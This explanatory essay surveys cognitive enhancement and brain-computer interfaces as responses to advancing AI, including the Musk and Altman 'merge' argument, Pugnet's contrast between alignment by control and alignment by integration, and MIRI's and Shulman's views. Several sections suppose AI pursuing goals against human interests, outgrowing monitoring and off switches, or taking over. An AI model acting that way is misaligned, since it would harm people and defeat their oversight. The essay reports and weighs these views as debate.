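# Enhancing the Human Brain to Keep Up with Artificial Intelligence

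## What cognitive enhancement is and why AI has made it urgent

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises a mental capacity, such as memory, attention or reasoning, in a person who is not ill. Examples include a student taking a friend's attention-deficit medication before an exam and a volunteer running a weak current through her scalp, hoping to learn faster. For decades the subject was debated mostly in medical ethics, where people argued about cheating in exams and the proper role of doctors. Some technologists, neuroscientists and philosophers now propose changing how the human brain works, including its emotions and habits of reasoning, because they expect artificial intelligence to outperform unaided people at most mental work.

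### Treatments, tools and enhancements

The usual definition contrasts enhancement with treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) defines an enhancement as a biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what health requires. Whether a technology counts as an enhancement therefore depends on how it is used. The same ankle-strengthening surgery is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants a competitive advantage. Developers of almost any enhancement can therefore justify their research by pointing to a medical use. Most of the neurotechnology in this debate (devices and methods that record or change the activity of the nervous system) was in fact first used with patients.

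The line between treatment and enhancement is harder to draw than the cyclist example suggests. Some writers let the medical professions decide what counts as treatment, but those professions have a long history of classifying new problems as medical. Others define treatment as restoring a person to the level of functioning typical for their age and sex. Vaccines don't fit that definition well, because they raise a healthy body's resistance above the normal range, and hardly anyone thinks doctors should stop giving them. A common reply is to define treatment in terms of diagnosable disease instead.

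The philosophers Erler and Müller (2025) accept in *AI as IA* that an intervention can be both a treatment and an enhancement. They count it as an enhancement if it improves functioning beyond the normal or gives someone a capability that normal humans lack. A device that lets a paralysed patient move a cursor by thought meets the second condition, even though its purpose is to restore ordinary computer use.

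AI puts more strain on another boundary, the one between enhancements and tools. A calculator gives its user the right answer without improving her arithmetic. Erler and Müller propose "intellectual augmentation" as the wider category, covering anything that improves a person's decisions or mental performance, whether or not it alters the person. A headset that stimulates the brain to sharpen concentration would be an enhancement. One that only beeps when its wearer's attention drifts may not be, but both are intellectual augmentation.

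Bostrom and Roache (2009) use the term more broadly. In *Smart Policy*, they count education, meditation, email and even the conventions of academic journals as cognitive enhancement, and they point out that the most dramatic gains so far have come from outside biomedicine. That is a fair corrective to a fixation on pills and implants, but the narrower usage has an advantage here because it separates improving a person's abilities from improving her work. Someone with a good AI assistant can produce much better work while her own abilities stay the same or decline for lack of practice.

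The extended mind thesis would remove the boundary altogether. The philosopher Andy Clark, one of its originators, holds that an outside resource can become part of a person's mind if it is reliably available and easy to consult, and the person trusts it more or less automatically. An assistant on a phone could meet these conditions. Erler and Müller consider the thesis too controversial to rely on heavily.

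### How the methods act on the brain

The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 thousandths of a volt below the outside. If that voltage rises past a threshold, sodium channels in the membrane open and the neuron fires, sending a pulse down its axon, the cell's long output fibre. *Ultrasound-Assisted multimodal neuromodulation via nanosystems*, a 2026 paper, describes this mechanism as the basis of electrical stimulation. At the far end, the axon typically releases a chemical messenger into a tiny gap before the next cell.

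**Stimulants and wakefulness drugs** act on the chemical messengers. Transporter proteins normally pump dopamine and noradrenaline out of the gap between neurons. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) and amphetamine block these pumps, so the messengers stay there longer. Szabadi (2025), in *Functional neuroanatomy of dopaminergic arousal systems*, argues that the extra dopamine keeps people awake mainly indirectly, through the nucleus accumbens, a reward centre, and the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. In mice, stimulating dopamine fibres that run to the nucleus accumbens raised arousal, but stimulating those that run to the prefrontal cortex did not. Modafinil also acts on the dopamine pump, but Szabadi classes it as atypical because it promotes wakefulness without the reinforcement that makes amphetamine addictive.

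In *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025) used brain scans to measure how closely activity in different regions rises and falls together in 5,795 children, 337 of whom had taken a stimulant that morning. The children who had taken stimulants differed from the others in networks for arousal and reward, and these differences resembled those associated with longer sleep. Attention networks showed no significant difference, although most people think of stimulants as attention drugs. Because children on stimulants may differ from other children in many ways, the researchers also scanned five healthy adults on and off methylphenidate, for about three hours each, and found the same main changes. The adult sample was small, but each adult served as their own comparison.

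Szabadi still attributes the drugs' cognitive benefits to dopamine acting on the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and self-control. Scans of a resting brain may not be able to rule that out. If Kay and colleagues are right, stimulants make people more awake and more willing to persist, which is different from improving their thinking.

**Magnetic stimulation** sends short pulses of current through a coil held against the scalp. The pulses produce a magnetic field that passes through the skull and induces electric fields in the brain strong enough to make neurons fire. *Roadmap towards personalized approaches and safety considerations in non-ionizing radiation* (Laakso, Paulides and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers increasingly model each subject's head to aim the field, and that results still vary a good deal from person to person.

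**Weak electrical stimulation** is gentler. In its most common form, transcranial direct current stimulation, electrodes on the scalp deliver one or two thousandths of an ampere for 20 to 40 minutes. The current changes how likely neurons are to fire but does not make them fire. It does this by shifting their resting voltage, according to *Neuromodulation and rehabilitation of post-stroke cognitive impairment* (2026). Cells under the positive electrode move closer to the firing threshold, and cells under the negative electrode move away from it. The effects of one session can last up to 90 minutes, according to *Focused Modulation of Brain Activity* (2025). The current spreads widely, so it cannot reach a deep structure such as the hippocampus, which is central to memory, without also affecting the cortex above it.

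**Focused ultrasound** can reach deep parts of the brain without surgery. A device outside the head sends pulses of sound to a chosen point, and the vibration excites or quiets the neurons there, depending on the location and the settings. Researchers have not established how the vibration does this. One possible explanation in *Focused ultrasound neuromodulation for psychiatric disorders* (2026) is that the pressure opens force-sensitive ion channels in the cell membrane.

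**Deep brain stimulation** requires surgery to place electrodes deep in the brain and wire them to a pulse generator in the chest, an arrangement that *Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025) compares to a pacemaker. Its established uses are medical, mainly treating Parkinson's disease and tremor. *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* (Neumann and Darmani, 2026) describes how the pulses, typically 130 to 180 a second, activate nearby axons and through them change activity in distant parts of the brain. The newest systems are closed-loop, meaning that they record brain activity and adjust stimulation in response. In Parkinson's disease, they track a rhythm of 13 to 35 cycles a second that accompanies slowness and stiffness. In a multicentre trial, patients on this adaptive setting had longer spells of good movement with less stimulation.

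**Brain-computer interfaces** link brain activity directly to a computer. They can record and decode brain activity ("reading") or change it, for example with small currents ("writing"). Reading does not always require an implant. BrainCo makes a headband that picks up electrical activity through the scalp and reports pupils' attention levels to their teacher. Some Chinese schools have tried it, which caused considerable controversy. Implanted electrodes require brain surgery but get a much sharper signal because they record from nearby cells. Software then learns which patterns of activity go with which intended movement. How much information these interfaces can carry is a separate problem. GESDA's *Cognitive Enhancement*, an undated forecast from a Geneva science foundation, predicts implants with millions of electrodes in about 25 years. It rules out a true fusion of brain and computer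 for the foreseeable future, because brains differ down to their individual neurons.

### Intelligence, rationality and emotion

The phrase "improves cognition" is vague. Bostrom and Roache divide cognition into perception, attention, understanding, memory and the use of information to guide behaviour, and a drug could help with one of these while harming another. People who take stimulants to stay awake, for instance, miss the sleep in which the brain consolidates memories.

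Intelligence, in the sense that IQ tests imperfectly measure, is roughly the ability to learn quickly and solve unfamiliar problems. Rationality is forming beliefs that fit the evidence and choosing actions that serve one's goals. A person can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, a gifted physicist might keep a failing investment for years because selling it would mean admitting a mistake. A higher IQ might only make him better at justifying that decision.

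Emotions such as fear, anger and affection influence both. They change what a person notices, what she wants and how long she keeps trying. They can help as well as distort. Someone who felt no fear, for example, would be slow to leave a burning building. Some proposals therefore aim at feelings and motives more than at reasoning power. Moral enhancement, for example, means changing motives or emotions by biological means so that people behave better. The findings of Kay and colleagues suggest that familiar "smart drugs" may already work partly on motivation, which includes effort and persistence.

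### From Licklider to Neuralink

The idea of joining people to computers is older than the personal computer. In 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider tried to record what he did during his working hours. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's data into comparable form. Once, he needed several hours of calculation to reach an insight that took a few seconds. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) concluded that machines should take over the clerical work. He hoped that human brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly", with people setting the goals, framing the hypotheses and judging the results.

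Licklider's paper called for shared computer time, better computer memory, programming languages and better means of input and output, but not for an implant. He soon had the chance to pursue these goals. In 1962 he became the first director of the computing office at ARPA, the US military's research agency, where he pushed for computers that many people could use at once. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) traces a line from his "network of thinking centers" to the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. People came to work with computers through screens and keyboards.

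Licklider also did not expect the partnership to last. He conceded "dominance in the distant future" to machines alone, and wrote that people would supply the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Based on that guess, he allowed five years to build the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

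Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016, with eight scientists and engineers, to build brain implants. Its first product lets people with paralysis control a computer by thought. By January 2026, 21 people had joined its trials, and in November the company got clearance for a pivotal trial in people with ALS, a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Musk's long-term goal is "symbiosis with artificial intelligence". Licklider also used the word "symbiosis", but he wanted to make good use of an interval before machines pulled ahead, while Musk wants to stop them from leaving people behind. His proposal and others like it, which would join human minds with AI through implants or closer and closer use, are called the merge.

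Advances in AI have made that worry much less remote. Erler and Müller set aside superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, as unlikely in the near term, and their examples of superhuman machines were chess and Go programs. As of December 2026, general-purpose AI models can do long jobs with little supervision, including programming work that would take a skilled engineer a day or more. They have settled famous open problems in mathematics. At the leading AI companies, they write most of the code and do a growing part of the research. Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, remains unsolved.

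### Matching AI, directing it, and solving the problems it raises

People who want to enhance the human brain because of AI may have quite different goals, and much of their disagreement comes from not stating those goals.

One aim of enhancement is to match AI, so that people can do the same work about as well and keep their jobs or influence. This is the most demanding aim because AI keeps improving. A single, fixed improvement in a person's abilities would let them keep up for a limited time at best. Enhancement would also have to reach a great many people, since enhancing only a minority would leave everyone else as far behind AI as before.

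Directing AI requires different abilities. A hospital manager does not need to operate better than her surgeons, but she must know what the hospital is for and notice when something has gone wrong. Philosophers speak of "meaningful human control" when a system's actions respond to human reasons and can be traced to a person who understands them. Licklider's division of labour was of this kind. Sound judgement and steady attention probably matter more for this than raw intelligence, until the machine's work becomes too difficult for its supervisor to check.

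The remaining aim is to solve the problems AI raises, including how to align it and how to design laws and institutions to govern it. For this aim, a few unusually capable people might be enough, and they would not have to keep pace with AI indefinitely if they found workable answers in time.

An intervention can serve one of these aims without serving another. A drug that kept a tired alignment researcher thinking clearly through the night might speed up her work on a hard problem, but it would not make her as capable as a machine that never tires. A faster implant would let its user give an AI system more instructions per minute, but this helps her direct it only if she knows what to ask for and can tell whether she got it.

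## The case for joining human minds to AI

People who argue for the merge want humans to go on directing AI, and most of them think humans can do that only by becoming, in some sense, part of it. The argument has several authors, who do not all accept every step. In its strongest form it runs like this:

1. AI will surpass unaided humans at nearly all mental work.
2. If humans and AI stay separate and both want to be dominant, they will come into conflict, and the more intelligent side will win.
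3. Humans could prevent this by directing AI, but talking, typing and reading are too slow a link between mind and machine.

Conclusion: humans should widen the link until person and machine act as one.

### Why they expect AI to surpass people

In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman treated it as close to certain that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces would all arrive, unless humanity destroyed itself first. He reasoned that scientific advances eventually happen unless the laws of physics prevent them. Elon Musk, in an interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, called it "obvious" that digital intelligence would exceed biological intelligence by a wide margin.

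The policy writer Dean Ball was more guarded in "Humanity's Next Leap," an early 2024 essay in his newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*. He expected limits on how intelligent any one AI system could become, but much looser limits on how many systems there would be. Everyone would start with a personal assistant, then have the equivalent of a ten-person company, and later a company of a hundred or a thousand. On this view, the number of competent machines would overwhelm people even if none were exceptionally intelligent.

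### Why staying separate looks dangerous

Altman argued that two species will fight if both want something only one can have, which in this case is to be the dominant species. He therefore called a merge between humans and AI "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative he saw was for humanity to act as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system, and then fade away. His argument is weak because it assumes that an AI would want dominance, and he gave no reason to expect that.

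Musk's version of the argument does not depend on AI competing with humans. He told Axios that humans became much smarter than other primates and pushed them into zoos and shrinking patches of jungle. Gorillas lost their habitat because people had other uses for the land, not because they competed with people to run the planet. In interviews for *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, a 2017 blog essay on Wait But Why, Musk said he feared that a vastly more intelligent AI would likewise pursue goals that conflict with human interests. He thought it was more likely to turn on humans the more separate it was from them. He also said that people who were left behind would become something like house cats, and that this would be one of the good outcomes.

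Musk also worries about who will own AI. He argues that someone with Superman's powers and Hitler's personality would endanger everyone else, but that if everyone had those powers, people could keep one another in check. He wants billions of people joined to AI and making decisions together, so that governments and large corporations do not monopolise intelligence. This argument applies even if AI never develops goals of its own, but it requires nearly everyone to get similarly powerful versions of the technology.

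Ball set aside the question of hostile AI. He worried about how people could keep control of a world in which everyone commands a huge staff of AI systems, and those systems deal with one another in ways nobody follows in detail. So a person can reject the idea of a war between humans and AI and still want the two to merge.

### Why they want a faster link

People instructing an AI on a phone type slowly, with two thumbs. Musk argued in 2017 that an AI held back by such a link would carry on by itself. According to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), a Chinese business news report, he told an interviewer in September 2026 that human communication peaks at about 100 bits per second, while computers exchange a trillion. (One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options.) He said that even a friendly AI would find talking to a person like talking to a tree, so anything that speeds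 up human communication would improve alignment.

By Musk's own figures, the machine is ten billion times faster. An implant that made people a thousand times faster would still leave a gap of ten million to one. When Tim Urban, who wrote the Wait But Why essay, raised a similar doubt about the difference in thinking speed, Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve every problem. He called increasing it "directionally correct" and asked why anyone would go in another direction.

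Musk imagines AI as a "tertiary layer" of the brain, on top of the limbic system, which he associates with feelings and urges, and the cortex, which does most of the thinking. A hungry person says "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry", and someone whose AI layer had just solved a problem would likewise say "I got it". The analogy also suggests why such an AI might keep serving its user. The cortex is much more intelligent than the limbic system, yet it spends a good part of its time satisfying the limbic system's urges.

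Urban was sympathetic to this idea but struggled with it. He understood it one night, but when he tried to explain it to a friend the next day, he no longer could. He kept going back to picturing a separate system that talked to him inside his head. If that picture is right, the AI remains what Musk called "other", however fast the connection is.

Some people who want a merge think it could happen without surgery. Altman said it might involve electrodes in the brain, or everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He thought it had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. These examples are odd evidence for a best-case scenario, since in both the machine controls the person.

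Ball expected non-invasive devices, perhaps earbuds that pick up brainwaves, to provide much of the augmentation, and he accepted that a better user interface might be enough. He was interested in tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot easily put into words. An AI with access to brain data might turn someone's half-formed idea for an essay, with all its connections to her other thoughts, into a precise instruction. He called augmentation "likely the only way" for people to keep up, but admitted that nobody knows whether it would work. He also expected people who merged with AI to outcompete those who did not. Although he is generally sceptical of regulation, he therefore thought governments would probably have to protect anyone who opted out.

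### Koch's crash programme and Horgan's doubts

The neuroscientist Christof Koch, who then ran the Allen Institute for Brain Science, argued for brain surgery in a 2017 *Wall Street Journal* essay, "To Keep Up With AI, We'll Need High-Tech Brains". He argued that magnetic stimulation from outside the skull would not be enough, because boosting the brain requires recording and controlling individual neurons. He thought future implants might let people acquire facts and skills without trying, and might even join two brains into a single conscious mind. He called for a "crash program" to develop safe, cheap and durable devices.

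The science journalist John Horgan replied in Scientific American's *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?*. He worried that criminals or governments could hack an implant. His main objection was that nobody understands the neural code, the rules by which brain activity represents perceptions, memories and decisions. He doubted that anyone soon would because Koch had told him, more than a dozen years earlier, that the code is almost certainly not as simple or universal as the genetic code, and that even hearing and smell seem to use different codes. Without understanding the code, it is hard to see how an engineer could write a new skill into someone's brain. Horgan added that half a century of experiments with neurotechnology for mental illness had produced little.

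His objection has held up better for writing to the brain than for reading from it. A reading device doesn't need a general theory of the neural code, because its software learns from examples. Writing has no such shortcut yet. In *Aren't you worried about mind control?*, Kozai (2026), who works on brain-computer interfaces, compares stimulation to trying to send one office a request by putting a charge on the wires that run through every office in the building. When researchers stimulate the brain's hand area, the person may feel buzzing from one electrode, tapping from the next and cooling from another, and the researchers can find out only by asking. When they stimulate the visual area, people see separate spots that do not add up to a picture, which is far from Koch's effortless learning.

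Horgan's worry about hacking has also gained support. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy and his colleagues found more than 300 vulnerabilities when they first examined the software of brain-computer interfaces in 2022. *Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) still describes that software as largely unguarded.

### "Phase Lock" and alignment by integration

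The most elaborate recent statement of the case is *Phase Lock* (2026), a 25-chapter manifesto by the French technologist Saturnin Pugnet. The title comes from physics, where an oscillator "locks" when its rhythm binds to that of an outside force. Pugnet thinks humanity and AI are about to lock together in the same way.

He starts from what he calls the bandwidth problem, which is that AI keeps getting more capable while people's ability to direct, understand and govern it does not keep up. People still steer it with keyboards, screens and clicks. This complaint is broader than Musk's, which is about the speed of messages. It is also less obviously about bandwidth, because a person can receive information faster without understanding more of it.

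Pugnet sees two ways to respond. "Alignment-by-control" constrains the machine from outside, with measures such as rules, monitoring and an off switch. "Alignment-by-integration" connects human values and intentions directly to the machine. He expects control to work for the next few years but thinks only integration can last. His reasoning seems to be that a constraint is useful only while somebody can tell whether the machine is obeying it, and that the bandwidth problem will eventually make this impossible.

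The two categories leave out much existing work on alignment. AI companies commonly have people compare a model's answers, then train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. This method tries to shape the model's aims rather than only constrain it from outside, and it doesn't require connecting anyone's brain to a machine. Therefore, even if control is shown to fail, it doesn't follow that people need brain-computer interfaces.

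Pugnet claims three functions for those interfaces:

- **A blueprint.** The brain is an existing intelligence, and studying it closely could show engineers how to design an aligned one.
- **A training signal.** AI could learn what people intend and value from their brain activity. At present it has to infer this from what they write and make.
- **Bandwidth.** The interface would widen the channel between mind and machine, and eventually expand the mind itself.

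Only the wider channel would make people more capable. A blueprint or a training signal would improve the AI, and people who never wore a device could benefit as long as enough others supplied the data. Pugnet's case therefore depends less on mass adoption than Musk's does, but it is also a weaker argument for enhancing the human brain.

The blueprint argument is the least convincing of these, because all humans have roughly the same brain design and some of them become tyrants. The training signal argument is stronger. *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* (Uko, 2026) reports on a system that detects a person's unspoken "that's not what I meant" reaction in their brainwaves, so that an AI that has misunderstood could try again. Such a signal could save a lot of tedious correction. But it doesn't show what the person wanted instead, and it appears only if she notices the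 mistake, which she may not do when the work is too difficult for her to check.

The last part of the argument is that time is limited. Pugnet describes a "Phase Lock Window", a brief period in which people can still set the terms on which they join with AI. The window closes once AI becomes too powerful to steer, and humans then lose their say permanently. Musk made a similar point in 2017, when he warned against developing superintelligence too far before a merged interface was ready. Both claims are about which technology should come first, and slowing AI down would help achieve that order as well as speeding implants up would.

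Pugnet devotes one chapter, "The Case Against the Case", to objections and another to what could go wrong with large-scale mind reading. An appendix lists predictions to revisit.

### What companies have built on the idea

Neuralink is the oldest of the ventures founded on this argument, and so far it has built a medical device. In January 2024 a surgeon gave its first implant to Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down since 2016 and operated a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. He now moves a cursor by thought. The electrodes record activity in the motor cortex, the area that controls movement, and a computer outside his head translates it into cursor movements. Vance's *LIFE* magazine story, *The Merge*, overstates this when it describes AI "fused right into his brain".

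A later demonstration came closer to Musk's purpose. Губайловский reports in *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли* that a participant in a Neuralink trial for people who have lost their speech called up Grok, an AI agent, by thought and gave it a task. But this was only a new way of giving an ordinary instruction, and it left person and machine as separate as they are when somebody types.

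Altman has now co-founded a company in the field, Merge Labs. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced in January that OpenAI was joining the company's first funding round, which raised about $250 million. Merge Labs wants to bridge "biological and artificial intelligence" with interfaces that combine biology, devices and AI and carry far more information than existing ones. Its founders include the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, the entrepreneurs Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, and Altman "in a personal capacity". OpenAI will also work with the company on AI models for science. Its stated reason for investing is that technology becomes more useful whenever people get a more direct way to express what they want. This is much milder than the argument in Altman's essay and does not mention rival species.

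A smaller company, Conduit, is trying to turn thoughts into text without surgery. As Bashkansky (2026) explains in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, volunteers write or do other things while a device records their brain activity, and a model learns to predict from the recording something close in meaning to what they wrote. Conduit is relying on quantity, with far more hours of recording than any university has collected. Bashkansky reports that each tenfold increase in recording time improves the match between predicted and actual meaning by the same amount. This is encouraging because the gains have not levelled off, but each further gain requires far more data than the last.

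Bashkansky thinks the decoding can work without being perfect. A noisy GPS signal cannot fix a driver's exact position in a city, but it is good enough when combined with a map and a planned route. Conduit's equivalent of the map is a language model with information about the context and the sort of thing the user tends to say. However, the noisier the signal, the more of the resulting "thought" is the model's guess. OpenAI likewise expects AI to interpret people's intentions from "limited and noisy signals", so both projects raise the question of whether the person or the AI is composing the instruction.

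In Bashkansky's forecast for 2027, a researcher wearing a headband glances over some results, and every ten seconds the system decodes her reactions and sends them to an AI agent as instructions, such as to relabel a plot or rewrite a paragraph. When she goes to make coffee and briefly thinks about a lunch appointment, the agent starts preparing material for it. Bashkansky expects that by 2030 AI companies will train their models directly on Conduit's encoded signals, without turning them into text, and that Conduit will begin work on implants and on writing to the brain. By 2035 the AI is meant to feel like another limb. Bashkansky adds that society might choose to pace its development of more powerful AI, but Pugnet, who sees the window closing, leaves little room for that possibility.

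In *The brain is overrated, part 2*, Cohen and Halassa (2026) doubt that a headband is the right instrument. They accept that consumer devices can record decent brain signals, but argue that most of these products are meant to measure the mind, and that an everyday wearable can often do that better through the body than through the brain.

### Who stands to gain

Nearly everyone who makes this argument would benefit if people believed it. Musk founded Neuralink, and Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which then received investment from the company he runs. Both men also build AI, so they are offering a remedy for a danger their other businesses help create. Bashkansky works for Conduit, and one of its founders went into neurotechnology after reading Musk's interview with Wait But Why. Horgan suspected that Koch was looking for a grand justification for the BRAIN Initiative, a multibillion-dollar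 federal research programme that helped fund Koch's institute.

Pugnet's connections are less direct. He is a venture capitalist and a founding member of Worldcoin, according to Foresight Institute's *Saturnin Pugnet*. Worldcoin, now called World, scans people's irises so that they can prove online that they are human. Altman co-founded and chairs the company behind it, Tools for Humanity, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The company's chief executive, Alex Blania, also co-founded Merge Labs, according to Foresight Institute's *Alex Blania*. Ball is the exception in this group. He wrote that he was not endorsing any company or technology.

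These financial interests give readers a reason to be careful with forecasts, such as Musk's estimate to Axios that symbiosis was "probably on the order of a decade" away, and with progress that only a company's own staff have measured. They don't make the argument wrong. Altman published his essay years before Merge Labs existed, so his belief came before the investment.

### What the argument depends on

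Besides the claim that AI will surpass unaided people, the conclusion needs all of the following to be true:

- AI that stays separate from people will endanger them, whether through rivalry, through indifference or by concentrating power in a few hands.
- Nobody can make separate AI safe enough by constraining or training it.
- The speed of the link is what limits people's ability to direct AI, more than their understanding or judgement.
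- Engineers can widen that link a great deal in healthy people, for writing as well as reading.
- They can do it before AI becomes too powerful to steer.
- A person joined to a much more intelligent machine will still be the one making the decisions.
- Enough people will be able and willing to join, and those who refuse will not simply lose out.

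## The case for smarter people who solve the problem without keeping pace

Some of the people most worried about AI think the merge cannot work, yet still want to raise human intelligence. They accept that no enhancement will keep people level with machines, but hope that somewhat smarter people could solve the problems AI raises, above all alignment, before anyone builds superintelligence. This plan requires less from the technology than a merge does, because most people could stay as they are, but it is far harder politically, because its best-known advocates want AI development to stop first.

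### Cyborg horses and the Model T

Those advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would wipe out humanity. They discuss the merge on the book's companion website, in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, and answer no.

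Yudkowsky and Soares compare augmented humans to cyborg horses. An engineer could in principle build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car, but not with the technology of 1908, when Ford's Model T went on sale. Even if work on the horse had begun two to twenty years before the first mass-market car, the fast car would still have come first. They think the same is true of AI and augmented humans, because human augmentation is still in its infancy and offers much less room than AI for producing ever greater intelligence.

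They are no more hopeful about brain-computer interfaces. Screens already get words into the brain well, so a useful implant would have to fit new knowledge into a person's existing beliefs and skills, which scientists are far from knowing how to do. Even a successful implant might not help, because someone who could download experiences and run ten computers by thought would face an AI that did the same things ten thousand times faster while running a million computers. They therefore call the attempt to keep up "doomed". They add that if scientists began to work out how the brain stores thoughts, AI researchers might use the half-understood results before the biologists had finished.

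The analogy leaves out that people can decide how fast AI develops, whereas horses had no say in how fast Henry Ford built cars. Yudkowsky and Soares know this. Their claim is about "unrestrained AI progress", and restraining that progress is the main part of their plan.

### What the smarter people would do

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that alignment is solvable in principle but beyond today's researchers. One reason they give in *Why would making humans smarter help?* is that a researcher's confidence that she has solved the problem is poor evidence that she has. They compare this to alchemists, who repeatedly fooled themselves into thinking they could turn lead into gold, even though believing this ought to feel different from knowing how to do it with nuclear physics. In most fields people can recover from such mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that a mistake about superintelligence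 would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

Their example of a better researcher is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks made its effects obvious. People "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising or looking only for evidence that they were right. Eventually they might expect an idea to work only when it would.

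This describes rationality at least as much as intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to assume that enough intelligence brings rationality with it, but Einstein spent roughly his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked.

Advocates of human enhancement object to having AI do the alignment research instead. They argue that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human scientists would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its proposals. Others would take that risk, including a commenter on *New cause area*, a 2026 post promoting work on human intelligence, who argued for aligning AI first and then using it to develop human enhancement much faster.

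Smarter people might also help even if they couldn't solve alignment. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that such people could design better treaties, policies and professional rules. They could also speed up medicine and other sciences, which would weaken the case for rushing to build superhuman AI.

*Resources for Chapter 13*, the online supplement to the book's chapter on shutting down AI development, calls for a long global ban on advanced AI development. Enhancement is one suggestion for using the time a ban would provide. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032. Even researchers well past Einstein's level probably couldn't align a superintelligence under the pressure of an arms race. The work would take many such researchers years or decades. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "very uncertain" that this would succeed,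 and they invite people who dislike the idea to support the ban anyway.

### Shulman and Bostrom on better decisions

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written with Bostrom on genetic enhancement, reached a similar view of keeping pace in 2023. In *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, he estimated that the available enhancements would let people keep up with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human mental abilities, for no more than "a few weeks or months". He argued that AI research would keep improving the machine half of any human-machine pair while the brain stayed much the same. The machine would soon contribute nearly everything, and the pair would be "basically" an AI system.

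Enhancement therefore has to help early, by improving initial decisions so that, for example, the first AGI is successfully aligned. This requirement is less demanding than Yudkowsky and Soares's. If a few decisions in a short period matter enormously, even a modest improvement in judgement could be valuable, provided the right people had it at the right time. But Shulman expected little enhancement of any sort before AGI.

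Shulman also saw little use for brain-computer interfaces in alignment. He argued that people shouldn't let an AI they don't trust read and write to their brains, and that an AI that is trying to help will understand them well enough when they speak. This is a serious difficulty for Pugnet's "alignment-by-integration", which relies on the connection to make AI trustworthy. Shulman did suggest one use that doesn't involve making anyone smarter. The interfaces could let American and Chinese leaders prove to each other that they were telling the truth about an AI treaty, which would give each more reason to keep it.

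Bostrom had discussed these options in *Superintelligence* (2014), which did much to make AI risk a serious academic subject. According to *SRG 4*, an online reading group's guide to the book, he thought that better nutrition and other current measures could raise intelligence modestly, and that genetic technologies might eventually produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived. He considered brain-computer interfaces an unlikely route to superintelligence because of the health risks, the difficulty of improving on eyes and hands, and bottlenecks inside the brain.

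In an article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom called enhancing humans first "perhaps the most attractive path" to machine superintelligence. He still expected machines to overtake people, because he thought the limits of machines lie far above those of any biological brain, and he thought enhancement would "hasten the day" when that happened.

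In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), the philosopher Gregor Betz maps the arguments in Bostrom's book, including those for and against human enhancement. Enhancement adds to the danger because it is itself a path to superintelligence. It also reduces the danger, because more capable people would be better prepared for the control problem, which is how to keep a superintelligence from acting against human interests. Both arguments appeal to Bostrom's principle of "differential technological development", the idea of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Because enhancement is both dangerous and protective, the principle alone can't settle whether to pursue it.

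### How long each route would take

The quickest methods of enhancing the brain already exist. A researcher can take modafinil after breakfast and be more alert before lunch, but nobody expects the drug to make her smarter than Einstein.

New methods for adults would take much longer. According to a 2026 *FAQ* by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on raising human intelligence, each experiment would take months or years and yield a single data point, partly because a volunteer might need that long to develop new ways of thinking. Animal tests can show whether a method is safe, but not whether it makes people smarter. An implant might need several tenfold increases in its number of electrodes, each requiring years of research. Benson-Tilsen expects the work to take decades without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Current funding is far smaller than that. A charitable fund's special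 round for human enhancement planned to give out $2–4 million in 2026, according to Benson-Tilsen's *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026).

Neuralink's record suggests that he is right about implants. The company took about eight years to put its first device in a patient. Its pivotal trial, the large study regulators usually want before they approve a device, is only for people who are ill. Healthy people would probably have to wait longer, because surgeons can justify less risk to someone who is well. Even an approved implant would spread slowly, since every user would need brain surgery.

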